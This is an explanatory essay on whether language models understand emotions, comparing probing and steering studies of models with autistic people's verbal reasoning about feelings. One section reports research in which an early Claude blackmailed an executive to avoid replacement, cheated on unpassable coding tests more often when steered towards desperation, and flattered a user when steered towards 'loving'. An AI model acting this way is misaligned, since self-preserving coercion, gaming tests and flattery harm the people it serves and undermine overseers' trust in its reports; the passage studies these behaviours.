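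When Sun and colleagues had the models write their own explanations first and then use them, all six became worse at matching the narrators' negative emotions. GPT-5.2's score fell by 0.10. The explanations tended to exaggerate the emotion. If they had only spelled out the reasoning the models already used to choose labels, adding them should have made little difference. An explanation that a model writes on request may therefore be a poor record of how it normally chooses a label.

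The models also did poorly at predicting where people would disagree. The researchers repeatedly asked four of them for ratings and checked whether the appraisal that varied most was also the one on which the human observers disagreed most. The two matched about 5% of the time or less, no better than picking one of the 22 appraisals at random. These models may be able to predict how a typical person would see an event but not which parts of it people see differently.

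### Predicting an action and explaining it

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's predictions of what a person will do were consistent with its conclusions about what the person was thinking. They studied only beliefs and desires, but the method would also suit emotions.

In their first puzzle, Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The experimenters told GPT-4o what was in each container, what Jason believed was in each and which fruit he liked, then asked which one he would open. They tested all 243 combinations. GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a formula based on Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking. A sensible Jason would open the nearby box 85% of the time, but GPT-4o was doing more than always answering "box", because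 that rule matched its predictions less well than the full formula did.

The experimenters then gave GPT-4o the same puzzle with a different story. Jason is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and he has beliefs about their genres instead of about fruit. Every fruit problem has an exact counterpart in the film version, so a model with a general grasp of beliefs and desires should answer both alike. GPT-4o's predictions in the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. When it worked backwards from what Jason did, its conclusions about his beliefs carried over fairly well (0.78), but its conclusions about what he liked barely did (0.18). Some of the difference may be reasonable, since a long wait and a short walk are not equally annoying, and a person's answers might also differ a little.

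The last test was for consistency. If GPT-4o is shown Jason walking to the basket and infers that he dislikes apples, then it should predict that he will walk to the basket when told that he dislikes apples and everything else is the same. Muchovej and colleagues found that its predictions and explanations were often inconsistent in this way. A model with a strange or mistaken theory of how people behave could still pass by applying it consistently. This makes the test fair to unusual minds, but it also means that passing would not show that the theory was right.

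Researchers could run the same check with the story of the man and the bank statements. A model might predict that he will ignore his brother's calls if he blames his brother, and answer them if he blames himself for not checking the account. If the model is then told that he ignored a call, it should rate it more likely that he blames his brother. A model that did this reliably, across many unfamiliar stories, would have much of the causal knowledge that correct labels don't test, whether or not it felt anything for the man. GPT-4o's failure on the simpler puzzles suggests that it lacked such knowledge, or at least could not apply it consistently. The experimenters used a version from May 2024, however, and newer models may do better.

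## How language models represent emotion internally

In behavioural tests, researchers infer how a model reaches its answers from the answers alone. They can also record every number the model calculates and change those numbers to see whether the answer changes. This allows a more direct test of premise 5, that language models label emotions in a way comparable to the one the argument attributes to autistic people, through words and without affective engagement.

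### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model processes text in layers. At every layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, about 2,000 to 4,000 numbers long in the small models that many of these experiments use. An attention step brings information from earlier tokens into each list, and a feed-forward step then processes each list separately. The model predicts the next word from the last token's list in the final layer.

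A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as "anger", from one of these lists. Most probes multiply each number by a weight and add up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Researchers choose the probe's weights so that angry texts score high and other texts score low, then test the probe on new texts. The weights also define a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The higher a text's score, the further its list of numbers lies in that direction.

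A successful probe shows that the model's internal activity contains information about emotion, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use activation interventions, which change that activity. They can copy activity from one text into the processing of another (patching), set parts of it to zero, or add a chosen direction. If adding the "anger" direction makes the model answer "anger" more often, activity in that direction can affect the answer.

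It may still be unclear what the activity represents. Keeman gives the example of a probe that responds to "I am absolutely furious about this". The probe may be detecting the speaker's anger, or only the word "furious". An intervention doesn't settle the question, because copying activity that represents the word could also push the model towards the answer "anger".

### Changing who is to blame

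In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used both methods on ten models from five developers. They used people's descriptions of events in their own lives. The writers had named the emotion they felt and rated each event on 23 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was and who caused it. Tak and colleagues analysed only the descriptions for which the model chose the same emotion as the writer, so their results cover only how models reach correct answers.

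The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle, at layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers also tried patching, copying the last token's activity from a description of one emotion into the model as it processed a description of another. This had no effect in the early layers, but from about layer 10 onwards it usually switched the answer to the emotion of the copied text. The last token first drew on emotionally important words in the description at layer 9. The model seems to collect the relevant information around these layers and largely determine the emotion well before the final layer.

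A program that only looked for words like "furious" would also draw on emotionally important words, as Keeman points out. A further experiment with appraisals is harder to explain this way. Tak and colleagues trained probes to read the writers' appraisal ratings, which gave them a direction for each appraisal. They removed whatever each direction shared with the other appraisals, then added it to Llama's activity at layer 9:

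new activity = old activity + β × appraisal direction

The number β sets the strength of the push, and a negative β reverses its direction. Strengthening the appraisal that someone else had caused the event made Llama answer "anger" more often, and weakening it made Llama answer "guilt" more often, as appraisal theory predicts. For example, the man in the college-fund story might feel guilt rather than anger if he blamed himself for never checking the account.

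But the "someone else caused this" direction may partly be an "anger" direction. Tak and colleagues found that appraisal directions tend to line up with the emotions that the theory pairs with them, and they did not remove this overlap. Adding the direction could therefore push Llama straight to "anger" without using any information about who was responsible. They acknowledge that appraisals inside the model may only be correlated with emotions, or may even result from them.

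They also ran these appraisal interventions on only one model, with about a billion parameters, and they report one result inconsistently. When they made an event both more pleasant and more clearly someone else's doing, they report more answers of "pride" and none of "joy" in the text, but more "joy" in the chart caption. Joy would fit the theory better, since people usually feel proud of what they have done themselves.

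Models also seem to confuse emotions because of how they represent them internally. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, used a separate program to break the activity of seven models into simpler patterns, then set individual patterns to zero to see which affected the answer. Fear depended on a few strong patterns. Disgust depended on many weak ones, which tended to be active at the same time as the patterns for anger and were often weaker than those patterns. People who label texts also often find disgust and anger together. In some models, disgust at contamination had different patterns from disgust at people who break social norms, though a model doesn't need to distinguish the two to give the label "disgust".

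### What RoBERTa learned from text alone

RoBERTa, the small model that matched writers' own emotion words slightly more often than GPT-4o did, was trained only on text. In *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, Li, Su and colleagues (2023) used it to test how much someone could learn about emotions from language alone.

People rated 27 emotions on 14 attributes, including how pleasant each one is and how closely it resembles a typical disgusted face. Li and colleagues then searched RoBERTa's 36,864 artificial neurons for ones whose activity differed between emotions in the same way as the ratings. A neuron that matched the ratings for pleasantness, for example, would respond similarly to joy and gratitude but differently to grief. The researchers found matching neurons for all 14 attributes, including resemblance to faces, even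 though RoBERTa was trained only on text.

RoBERTa also judged whether Reddit comments expressed each emotion, with accuracy ranging from 68% for realization to 96% for gratitude. For 12 of the 14 attributes, accuracy fell more when Li and colleagues set the attribute's neurons to zero than when they zeroed an equal number of random neurons. The attributes that mattered most in RoBERTa's judgments also tended to matter most when people judged how similar two emotions were (correlation 0.47).

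RoBERTa learned how emotions relate to one another from what people write, and it uses that knowledge. This resembles what blind people know about colour. Li and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results whether emotional feelings are rooted in language. They also did not remove emotion words from the comments. People who are grateful online often write "thanks", which may be why RoBERTa did best on gratitude.

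### Removing the emotion words

To find out whether models need emotion words, Keeman wrote 96 short scenes for *Whether, Not Which* that convey an emotion only through events and behaviour. In one, a woman sits at a table set for two, with an untouched plate, a photograph and a small urn across from her. The scenes cover eight emotions, each in three kinds of situation. Keeman also wrote 96 matching scenes with no emotional content, and the study used 80 ordinary texts with emotion words for comparison.

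The six models were Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 9 billion, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a version also trained to follow instructions. Keeman scored the probes by how likely they were to rank a random example of a category above a random text from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

| Model | Emotional or neutral, without emotion words | Which of eight emotions, with emotion words | Which of eight emotions, without emotion words |
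|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama 1B, instruction-trained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-trained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 9B, instruction-trained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The probes distinguished emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly, even in early layers. Without emotion words, scores for telling the eight emotions apart fell by about 5 to 7% in the smallest models and by 1 to 2% in the larger ones. Keeman concludes that models have one mechanism for detecting that a text is emotional and another for identifying which emotion it conveys.

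The emotional scenes were also more vivid than the neutral ones, so Keeman tested the probe on 24 vivid descriptions of things like watchmaking and tidal flats. On average, it gave them only a 4% probability of being emotional. But nobody in these descriptions had anything at stake, so the probe might respond to important events in people's lives rather than to emotion. A better check would use scenes in which something important happens to people who have no emotional reaction to it.

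The scores for telling eight emotions apart may also be somewhat too high, because each emotion had four scenes about the same kind of situation. A probe tested on one grief scene about a death had probably trained on others. The best evidence comes from probes that Keeman trained on the texts with emotion words and tested on the scenes, which had none. This avoids the overlap, and the probes still scored between 0.81 and 0.94. So part of what these models represent when someone writes "I was devastated" must also be present when they process the untouched plate and the urn.

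The smallest models still seem to use emotion words as a shortcut. When Keeman disabled the attention step at layer 9 of the instruction-trained Llama 1B, accuracy fell by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on scenes without them. Keeman counted a step as critical if disabling it cut accuracy by more than 20%. Of the model's 16 attention steps, one was critical on texts with emotion words and 12 were critical on scenes without them. The models with 8 or 9 billion parameters had at most one critical attention step on either kind of text. This is a little like shallow compensation, in which a person does well until the usual cue is missing, but the shortcut seems to matter much less in larger models.

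### A matched pair

The college-fund scene comes from *AIPsy-Affect*, a larger set of 480 texts released by Keeman. The set includes 192 emotional scenes, each with a neutral counterpart. The college-fund scene's counterpart has the same characters and objects and is almost exactly as long.

| Emotional scene | Neutral scene |
|---|---|
| The father has thrown the statements across the floor. | The father has sorted the statements on the table. |
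| The college fund is empty. | The college fund has grown by 4% in a quarter. |
| His brother signed for six withdrawals in nine months. | His brother co-signed the original account, which has had six automatic deposits in nine months. |
| In the week of the last withdrawal, his brother told him to save more. | In the week of the last deposit, they had dinner. |
| He keeps picking up the phone and putting it down. | He picks up the phone to check the account, then updates a spreadsheet. |

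Neither scene contains a word for anger, so a probe that separates them cannot be relying on such words. It could still be relying on other words that suggest trouble, such as "zero" and "thrown". Keeman found that a simple program that scores text by its positive and negative words could detect a difference between the emotional and neutral scenes, mainly because of situational words like "withdrawal" and "died".

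An existing emotion classifier did much worse at naming the emotions. It was right 82.5% of the time on texts with emotion words but only 5.2% of the time on the new scenes. Random guessing among its seven labels would have been right 14.3% of the time. The classifier rated the emotional scenes as more emotional than the neutral ones, but on average gave them less than a 50% chance of being emotional. It is a smaller relative of RoBERTa, trained on Reddit comments from the same collection that Li and colleagues used, so some of RoBERTa's success on those comments may also have depended on emotion words.

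### Problems with the evidence

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote all the emotional scenes alone, and no independent panel checked that readers would name the intended emotions. The probes therefore measure how well a model's activity matches the emotions one expert intended. If people often disagreed about a scene's emotion, a perfect score would be less impressive and perhaps a reason for doubt.

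The patching results in *Whether, Not Which* have a more serious problem, because patching also worked when the emotions didn't match. Keeman copied activity from texts with emotion words into the processing of scenes without them. When both conveyed the same emotion, the success rate was 87.5%, based on only eight pairs. When the emotions differed, such as rage in the text and grief in the scene, all 17 attempts succeeded.

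The meaning of this result depends on what counts as success. Keeman first defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the copied text. By that definition, the model moved from "grief" towards "rage", so the copied activity carried a specific emotion, as in the experiments by Tak and colleagues. But Keeman then explains the 17 successes by saying that the model correctly identified the emotion in the scene, grief. On this account, the copied activity carried only a general signal that something emotional was happening.

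These explanations are incompatible, and only the one about a general signal supports Keeman's claim that the two mechanisms are causally separate. Keeman also says the pattern is consistent across all six models, but the results table covers three. The code and data are public, so researchers can check which definition the analysis used.

It is also unclear how central emotion is to the way these models organise text, since a probe can find emotion in activity that mostly reflects other things. In four of the six models, activity grouped more by whether a text contained emotion words than by which emotion it conveyed. Keeman also tested whether scenes with the same emotion produced more similar activity than scenes with different emotions, even when the situations differed. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction, although with so few scenes they could easily have missed a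 real effect.

### 171 emotions in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each one, they had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. Their instructions told Claude never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. (Keeman describes these stories as naming the emotion, which conflicts with those instructions.)

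They then recorded Claude's activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity from the 50th token onward, because the emotion should be apparent by then. They subtracted the average across all the emotions to get a direction for each one. They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional conversations.

The directions for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, were similar. The 171 directions differed mainly by whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant, and this closely matched people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.81. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising because much simpler language programs might show the same structure. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on a Gemma model and found a correlation of 0.72. When a text contained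 the emotion word, the direction was most active on that word only 6.1% of the time. This is evidence against the directions being only word detectors, but at least 52% of them were most active on tokens with no conceptual content of their own, so it is not always clear what they respond to.

One of the tests on Claude resembles a conflict test. A user says he feels great because Tylenol has stopped his pain, and he asks for help getting more. In one version he has taken 1,000 milligrams, a safe dose, and in the other he has taken 8,000, a dangerous one. Only one digit differs, but the "terrified" direction in Claude's later layers was much more active for the dangerous dose. A program that relied on emotion words would find only "great" in both versions. The activity can't represent what the user feels, because he isn't frightened. It may represent the danger he is in or the alarm that a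 reply should convey.

### Keeping track of who feels what

A model that only linked texts with emotions could not identify which person in a conversation was angry. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude's activity distinguishes between the two speakers' emotions, using written dialogues between a person and an AI assistant with a randomly chosen emotion for each. They trained separate probes for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's.

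Claude's activity represents the current speaker's emotion with one set of directions and the other participant's emotion with another, and the two sets were nearly unrelated. While an angry user is speaking to a calm assistant, for example, the first set represents the user's anger and the second represents the assistant's calm. When the assistant replies, the first set represents the assistant's emotion and the second represents the user's. The direction for the speaker's anger is almost the same whether the speaker is the user or the assistant, and it stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the user and assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

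Claude's activity also linked emotions to particular people. When a text described one person as calm and another as angry, a later word such as "her" reactivated the emotion of the person it referred to. Making this link is a basic part of working out what someone feels. In the college-fund story, a reader has to connect the anger to the father, not the brother who caused it.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked in Claude for an emotion that stays active throughout a conversation, as a person's sadness can last through a cheerful film. One probe identified a character's hidden emotion from 15 possibilities 76% of the time. But on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training texts. Claude seems instead to use attention to retrieve emotions from earlier in the text when they become relevant.

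### What changing the directions did

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect Claude's behaviour. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities and ranked all 64 with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while Claude processed an activity's description raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, Claude would choose an activity over an otherwise equal one about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile". This may partly be because the added direction changed what the activity seemed to involve, just as someone who would happily help a neighbour might refuse if the neighbour seemed hostile.

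The changes also affected more complicated behaviour. An early version of Claude played an AI assistant at a fictional company and learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Claude blackmailed him in 22% of trials. This rose to 72% when the researchers added the "desperate" direction and to 66% when they subtracted "calm". Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" lowered it to zero.

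Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made blackmail less common, so good or bad mood alone does not explain the results. Adding a little anger made blackmail more common, but with a lot of anger Claude told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. This fits how rage can make people act against their own plans.

The tone of a model's reply can be a poor guide to its internal activity. The researchers gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Its rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as they went from subtracting the "desperate" direction to adding it. In one example, Claude cheated after calm, methodical reasoning that showed no sign of desperation.

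Other directions affected how Claude treated people. One user believed his paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally disagreed politely and suggested he test the idea by painting something specific and dating it. With the "loving" direction added, it told him his art was a gift and encouraged him to paint happier things. This reply sounded more caring but was worse for him.

### Do these directions work like emotions?

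Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that representations of emotion make it behave somewhat as someone with those emotions would. They do not claim it feels anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. They argue that an emotion has two functions, to interpret a situation and to reorganise how a person responds to it.

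Some critics accept that Claude does some of the interpreting, but think the emotion directions in its internal activity are too consistent to be emotions. Brain-imaging studies have not found a reliable pattern of activity for each human emotion, and the same emotion can look different from one occasion to the next. These critics think a consistent "fear" direction is more like a learned concept of fear. This objection is not very strong, because the method would produce a single direction even if Claude's activity varied. It averages Claude's activity across 1,200 stories about fear, which hides how much the activity differs from one frightening situation to another.

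Goldenberg and Gross's objection about reorganisation is stronger. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They argue that nothing similar happens in Claude, because each token passes through the same fixed sequence of calculations. An emotion direction affects the next word, but so does every other feature of the text.

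*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, suggests a possible answer. It argues that emotion directions influence the model's whole range of behaviour, and that attention can retrieve them from earlier in a conversation, so past emotional content continues to shape later processing. A model's attention can also change even though its sequence of calculations is fixed, because what the attention step draws on depends on the activity it receives. Fear can likewise change what a person attends to without first rewiring their brain.

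But this answer shows only that reorganisation is possible. In the blackmail experiment, the researchers kept adding the "desperate" direction, so it cannot show that desperation would last by itself. A better test would present a threat in the text, leave the model's internal activity unaltered, and measure whether attention concentrates on the threat and stays there after the conversation moves on. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept sustained changes of this kind as evidence of emotion, even in a system without a body.

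### A model of other people's feelings

Goldenberg and Gross do not dispute that Claude represents concepts of emotion, and such concepts are what someone needs to work out another person's feelings. Part of premise 5 therefore looks doubtful. The models received only text in these experiments, but the larger ones hardly depended on emotion words. The models' activity reflects what has happened and, at least in Claude, who feels what. This is some of the causal knowledge that a correct label alone does not show. It fits the results of CAREBench, in which the stronger models changed their predictions when the explanation of an event changed. The evidence is still patchy, since the work on appraisals used one very small model and the work on tracking who feels what used Claude.

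Premise 5 also requires that models lack affective engagement, which these experiments do not settle. Affective engagement is defined to include motivation. The "loving" direction became more active just before Claude replied to users in a wide range of moods, and adding that direction changes what Claude says. This looks a little like being moved to help, but it could also be preparation to write in a caring tone.

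Claude uses nearly the same direction for a user's anger and its own, but this does not show that Claude feels anger. Simulation theorists point to a similar overlap in people, arguing that someone recognises anger by using some of the same processes that make her angry. That overlap can tell us something about how people recognise anger in others because we already know that they feel it, but we do not know whether Claude does. A novelist also uses one concept of anger for every character, including a narrator who shares her name, and can write an angry scene without being angry.

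## How far autistic people and language models can be compared

The fifth premise of the argument from compensation is that language models label emotions by a process comparable to the one some autistic people use. The two groups are alike mostly in their test scores, and they differ in how they learned about emotions and what else they can do with that knowledge.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

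For the comparison to work, autistic people and language models should both label emotions correctly, rely on verbal knowledge to do it, and make mistakes when the wording is misleading.

Some autistic people label emotions as well as non-autistic people do, and the language models that Schlegel and colleagues tested scored well above people on emotion tests.

An autistic person who relies on verbal mediation describes in words a face she can see, whereas a text-trained model learns only from text, so its knowledge is verbal in origin however it uses it. Inside the larger models, recognising an emotion hardly depended on emotion words, which one would not expect if the models relied on a stored list of rules.

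In tests where words conflicted with other emotional cues, some autistic people and some language models tended to judge the emotion by the words. This is some evidence that misleading words affect both, but the human experiments were small, and the models were poor at recognising emotion in voices anyway.

The differences are larger than the similarities. An autistic person has a body that tenses and blushes, emotions of her own, and a life among other people. If she misreads a colleague, he may stop asking her to lunch, and she may then change the rule she used to read him. Training also corrects a model's errors, but these are errors in predicting the next word rather than in reading someone it will interact with again.

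The word "compensation" does not really fit a text-trained model either. Autistic people who compensate work around a route that most people use, often with effort, but a model that has only ever received text has no other route to work around.

Researchers can block a person's verbal workaround to see what she can still do without it. They can't do the same with a text-only model, because removing the words would leave it with no input. The idea of a workaround fits models that accept sound a little better, because a model that relies on the transcript of a recording could have used the speaker's tone instead.

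### The same stories for people and ChatGPT

Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, compared autistic people and models directly. They gave 51 autistic people without intellectual disability 58 short stories and asked what the main character felt. Another 13 stories tested whether people understood things such as lies, jokes and irony. For comparison, they recruited a separate group of 54 non-autistic people for each test. They also gave the same stories to two versions of ChatGPT. All the testing was in Italian.

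| Average number correct | Non-autistic people | Autistic people | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions (58 stories) | 40.2 | 35.2 | 31 | 38 |
| Other mental states (13 stories) | 11.5 | 9.5 | 11 | 13 |

Attanasio and colleagues describe ChatGPT's accuracy as halfway between the two groups. ChatGPT-4's accuracy on emotions did not differ significantly from either group's. But with 58 stories, a gap smaller than about 12 percentage points would not be significant, and the human groups were only about 8 points apart.

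ChatGPT-4 and the autistic group got similar totals but had different weaknesses. More than half of the gap between the two human groups came from stories about embarrassment, the only emotion on which they differed significantly. ChatGPT-4 did better than the autistic group on those stories. Its weak points were sadness and anger, but the two human groups had the same average on sadness and nearly the same average on anger.

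The other test gives the comparison more support. ChatGPT-3.5 failed two of the 13 stories, and they were the two that autistic participants failed most often. If its mistakes had fallen at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 78. But the two stories may simply be hard. One is about a double bluff. In the other, a woman says she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes one. ChatGPT-3.5 recognised that she was trying to persuade someone but did not conclude that she was lying.

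Attanasio and colleagues also liken ChatGPT's long, hedged answers to some autistic participants' replies, but acknowledge that they did not compare the styles systematically. This likeness is weak evidence about reasoning, because a chatbot's wordiness depends heavily on how its developers trained it, and a user can often remove it by asking for a one-word answer.

### Albergo's two studies

Albergo, in *Decoding Minds*, a doctoral thesis from 2023–24, also covers autism and ChatGPT, but in separate studies with no task in common.

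In one study, 35 autistic and 35 non-autistic children watched videos of a hand reaching for a bottle and judged whether the person was about to pour from it or put it in a box. Half of the videos showed autistic children's hands. On average, only the non-autistic children did better than chance. A statistical analysis picked out the children whose answers depended on details of the movement. Within each group, these children tended to use the informative details only when the hand belonged to someone from their own group. The autistic children among them often drew the wrong conclusion from those details. That result comes from only five autistic children for one set of videos and nine for the other.

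In the other study, Albergo compared answers about stories from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model with answers from people who reported no psychiatric history. The main tests had 250 human participants, and follow-up experiments brought the total to 1,907. GPT-4 matched people on irony and hints and beat them on stories about lies and misunderstandings. It did much worse on faux pas, in which someone gives offence by accident. In one example, Jill has just bought new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. GPT-4 identified such remarks as hurtful, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it answered that the story did not make this clear.

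When Albergo then asked whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every item right. Albergo concludes that GPT-4 could make the inference but tended not to commit to an answer, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to avoid unsupported statements. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) also found many expressions of uncertainty in GPT-4's answers, although in that study GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on faux pas and did better than people with autistic traits.

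Albergo's thesis therefore gives little support to premise 5. The autistic children had trouble interpreting movement, which a text-only model never receives, whereas GPT-4 had trouble committing to an answer.

Albergo also suggests that people and models with equal scores may have done different tasks. To predict that someone will look for an object in the wrong place, a person has to set aside her own knowledge of where it is. This may not be hard for a system with no body or viewpoint of its own. A model that passes may therefore have solved an easier problem than the one autistic and non-autistic people both have to solve.

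### Sarcasm in 2023

Yakura (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability Using a Psychiatric Screening Tool*, drew a closer parallel by giving language models a test that Adachi and colleagues had designed to distinguish children with Asperger syndrome from children with similar behaviour, such as those with ADHD. The test has five questions about metaphors and five about sarcasm. Children with Asperger syndrome often understood the metaphors but struggled with the sarcasm.

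GPT-4 got four metaphors right but only one sarcastic remark. On the sarcastic remarks, 199 children without intellectual disability had averaged 3.3 correct answers, and 66 children with Asperger syndrome had averaged 1.8. In one question GPT-4 got wrong, an old lady walks into an overgrown garden and remarks on how beautiful it is. GPT-4 was asked what she thinks of the garden and chose "lovely" instead of "messy".

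GPT-4 got one of the five questions right, but each question has five options, so guessing would also get one right on average. Someone with a 66% chance of answering each question correctly, the rate of the larger group of children, would score one or zero only about 5% of the time, so GPT-4 was probably worse than those children at these questions. But five questions are too few to show that it resembled the children with Asperger syndrome in particular.

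Yakura notes that researchers have linked sarcasm to the amygdala and suggests that models may need a different kind of training to understand sarcasm. The link is a doubtful explanation of autism, and a model has no amygdala. Yakura also warns that a model's behaviour may not mirror human neurology.

Even in 2023, language models did not miss sarcasm on every test. In April of that year, Albergo's team tested GPT-4 on short stories with ironic remarks, and it scored almost perfectly. In one story, Cheryl sees no flowers beside Lisa's hospital bed and says that Lisa's boyfriend "really cares". *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 matched adults overall on questions about what one person thinks another believes, and beat them when the thoughts were nested six deep. Newer models also seem to detect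 sarcasm in television clips, though they often misname the speaker's emotion. The 2025 overview *At the heart of human communication* still describes weaknesses in how language models use language in context, but these are no longer specifically a failure to notice sarcasm. Because the likeness to autism varies with the test and the version of the model, it is a poor basis for claims about how models work in general.

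### The parity argument

The comparison can also be used in defence of models.

1. Some autistic people work out how others feel by reasoning in words.
2. When they do this well, they understand how others feel.
3. If a way of reaching an answer counts as understanding in one case, it counts in every case.

So reasoning in words cannot by itself disqualify a language model from understanding how people feel.

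Premise 1 has some support, although nobody knows how many autistic people it describes. Premise 2 is plausible if doing it well includes explaining and predicting feelings as well as naming them. It contradicts the argument from compensation's claim that understanding requires affective engagement.

Premise 3 applies only if the person and the model reach the answer in the same way. Two pupils can write out the same proof when only one of them could adapt it to a different triangle. Similarly, a person and a model may both work with words while only one of them could say how the man in the college-fund story would feel if his brother had been paying for a child's surgery. The parity argument removes one objection to models without showing that any model understands anything.

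It is also fair to ask a model more questions than we would ask a person before giving it the same credit, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in a model. This is not a double standard as long as a good enough set of answers would settle the matter.

### Does a person's own emotional life make the difference?

One reply is that an autistic person's words connect to feelings she has had. She knows what "betrayed" means partly because someone once let her down, while a model has only other people's descriptions of betrayal. Most autistic people could give this reply themselves, and Keating and colleagues' findings on autistic adults' emotional experiences support it.

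This reply is reasonable, but it shifts the question from reasoning in words to what lies behind the words. To see how much has to lie behind them, suppose a woman has severe alexithymia of the kind that weakens emotional reactions and, as far as she can tell, has never been furious. From novels and years of watching her family, she has learned to explain anger very well. She says the man will probably ignore his brother's calls, and that getting the money back would calm him more than an apology.

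Requiring someone to have felt strong anger in order to understand it seems too strict, at least if understanding means knowing an emotion's causes and effects. She would fail that requirement, although nothing she says about anger is wrong. A weaker requirement is that something must have mattered to the person or model. She meets it easily, because she has been in pain, wanted company and minded being cheated, even if only mildly. A language model may not meet it.

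The weaker requirement is more plausible, but it does not support the argument from compensation, because nothing in the requirement depends on autism. What past feelings are supposed to contribute also matters. If they help her notice things, a model without them should make mistakes that she does not, and researchers can look for those mistakes. If they do not change any of her answers, the model may not know what anger is like but still be able to explain it.

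### Who gets credit for passing

Psychologists have not always applied the same standard to everyone. In *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, LaCroix (2023) criticises the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. That claim became influential after a 1985 experiment in which children watched a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave, after which another doll, Anne, moved it to a box. When asked where Sally would look for the marble, 16 of the 20 autistic children wrongly chose the box, while most of the other children chose the basket.

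However, four autistic children had passed, and in later experiments the proportion who failed ranged from 10% to 85%. LaCroix also cites evidence that vocabulary predicts success better than an autism diagnosis does. In 1994 Francesca Happé wrote that autistic people who passed might only be "hacking out" a strategy. Paul Bloom and Tim German later wrote that typical three-year-olds, who often fail, "surely" have a theory of mind. Researchers could thus credit a non-autistic child who failed with a theory of mind while denying that credit to an autistic child who passed.

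It is fair to ask how someone passed if the question applies to everyone and evidence can answer it. Happé herself later worked with Livingston on a definition of compensation that researchers could test. Without a testable definition, people can dismiss any correct answer as "hacking out", whether it comes from a person or a model.

Scoring can also hide good reasoning. LaCroix quotes autistic commentators who think the best answer is that Sally will very likely look in the basket but might look elsewhere, for instance because she knows that Anne likes to play tricks. Their answer is much like GPT-4's refusal to say whether Lisa knew about the curtains. The two answers may have quite different causes, but a strict scorer would treat the caution in both as a failure to understand.

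LaCroix criticizes philosophers mainly for taking the supposed deficit for granted and using autism as a thought experiment. Some start from the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind and conclude that they cannot know their own minds, or that they fall outside the moral community. Others can then discount the testimony of autistic people who object, because the theory implies that autistic people do not know themselves.

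LaCroix does not discuss AI, but much the same complaint applies to the argument from compensation. The argument uses autistic people to make a point about language models, and its claim that autistic people label emotions without affective engagement has little support.

LaCroix's own case may be overstated. The critical blog post *Is there really no theory of mind deficit in autism?* points out that much of the research on whether autistic children understand intentions, including several studies LaCroix cites, used simple actions such as reaching or pulling things apart. A child might predict these from the objects alone. The autistic group that Attanasio and colleagues tested also scored lower on average. But a lower average supports a much weaker claim than the one philosophers relied on, which was about all autistic people.

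### The charge of dehumanisation

In *On Not Being Human* (2007), Morton Ann Gernsbacher, then president of the Association for Psychological Science, objected to a psychologist's book that placed autistic people "together with robots and chimpanzees". The psychologist had claimed that all three lack humans' inborn ability to work out beliefs and intentions. Gernsbacher replied that not all autistic people fail tests of this ability and some other people do, and that people would call such statements about other minorities hate speech.

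Many autistic people are already stereotyped as robotic, and comparing them with chatbots on the subject of feelings repeats that insult. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* describes research on two ways of seeing people as less than human. People tend to associate others with animals when those others seem to lack qualities unique to humans, such as politeness, and with robots when they seem to lack qualities basic to human nature, such as curiosity.

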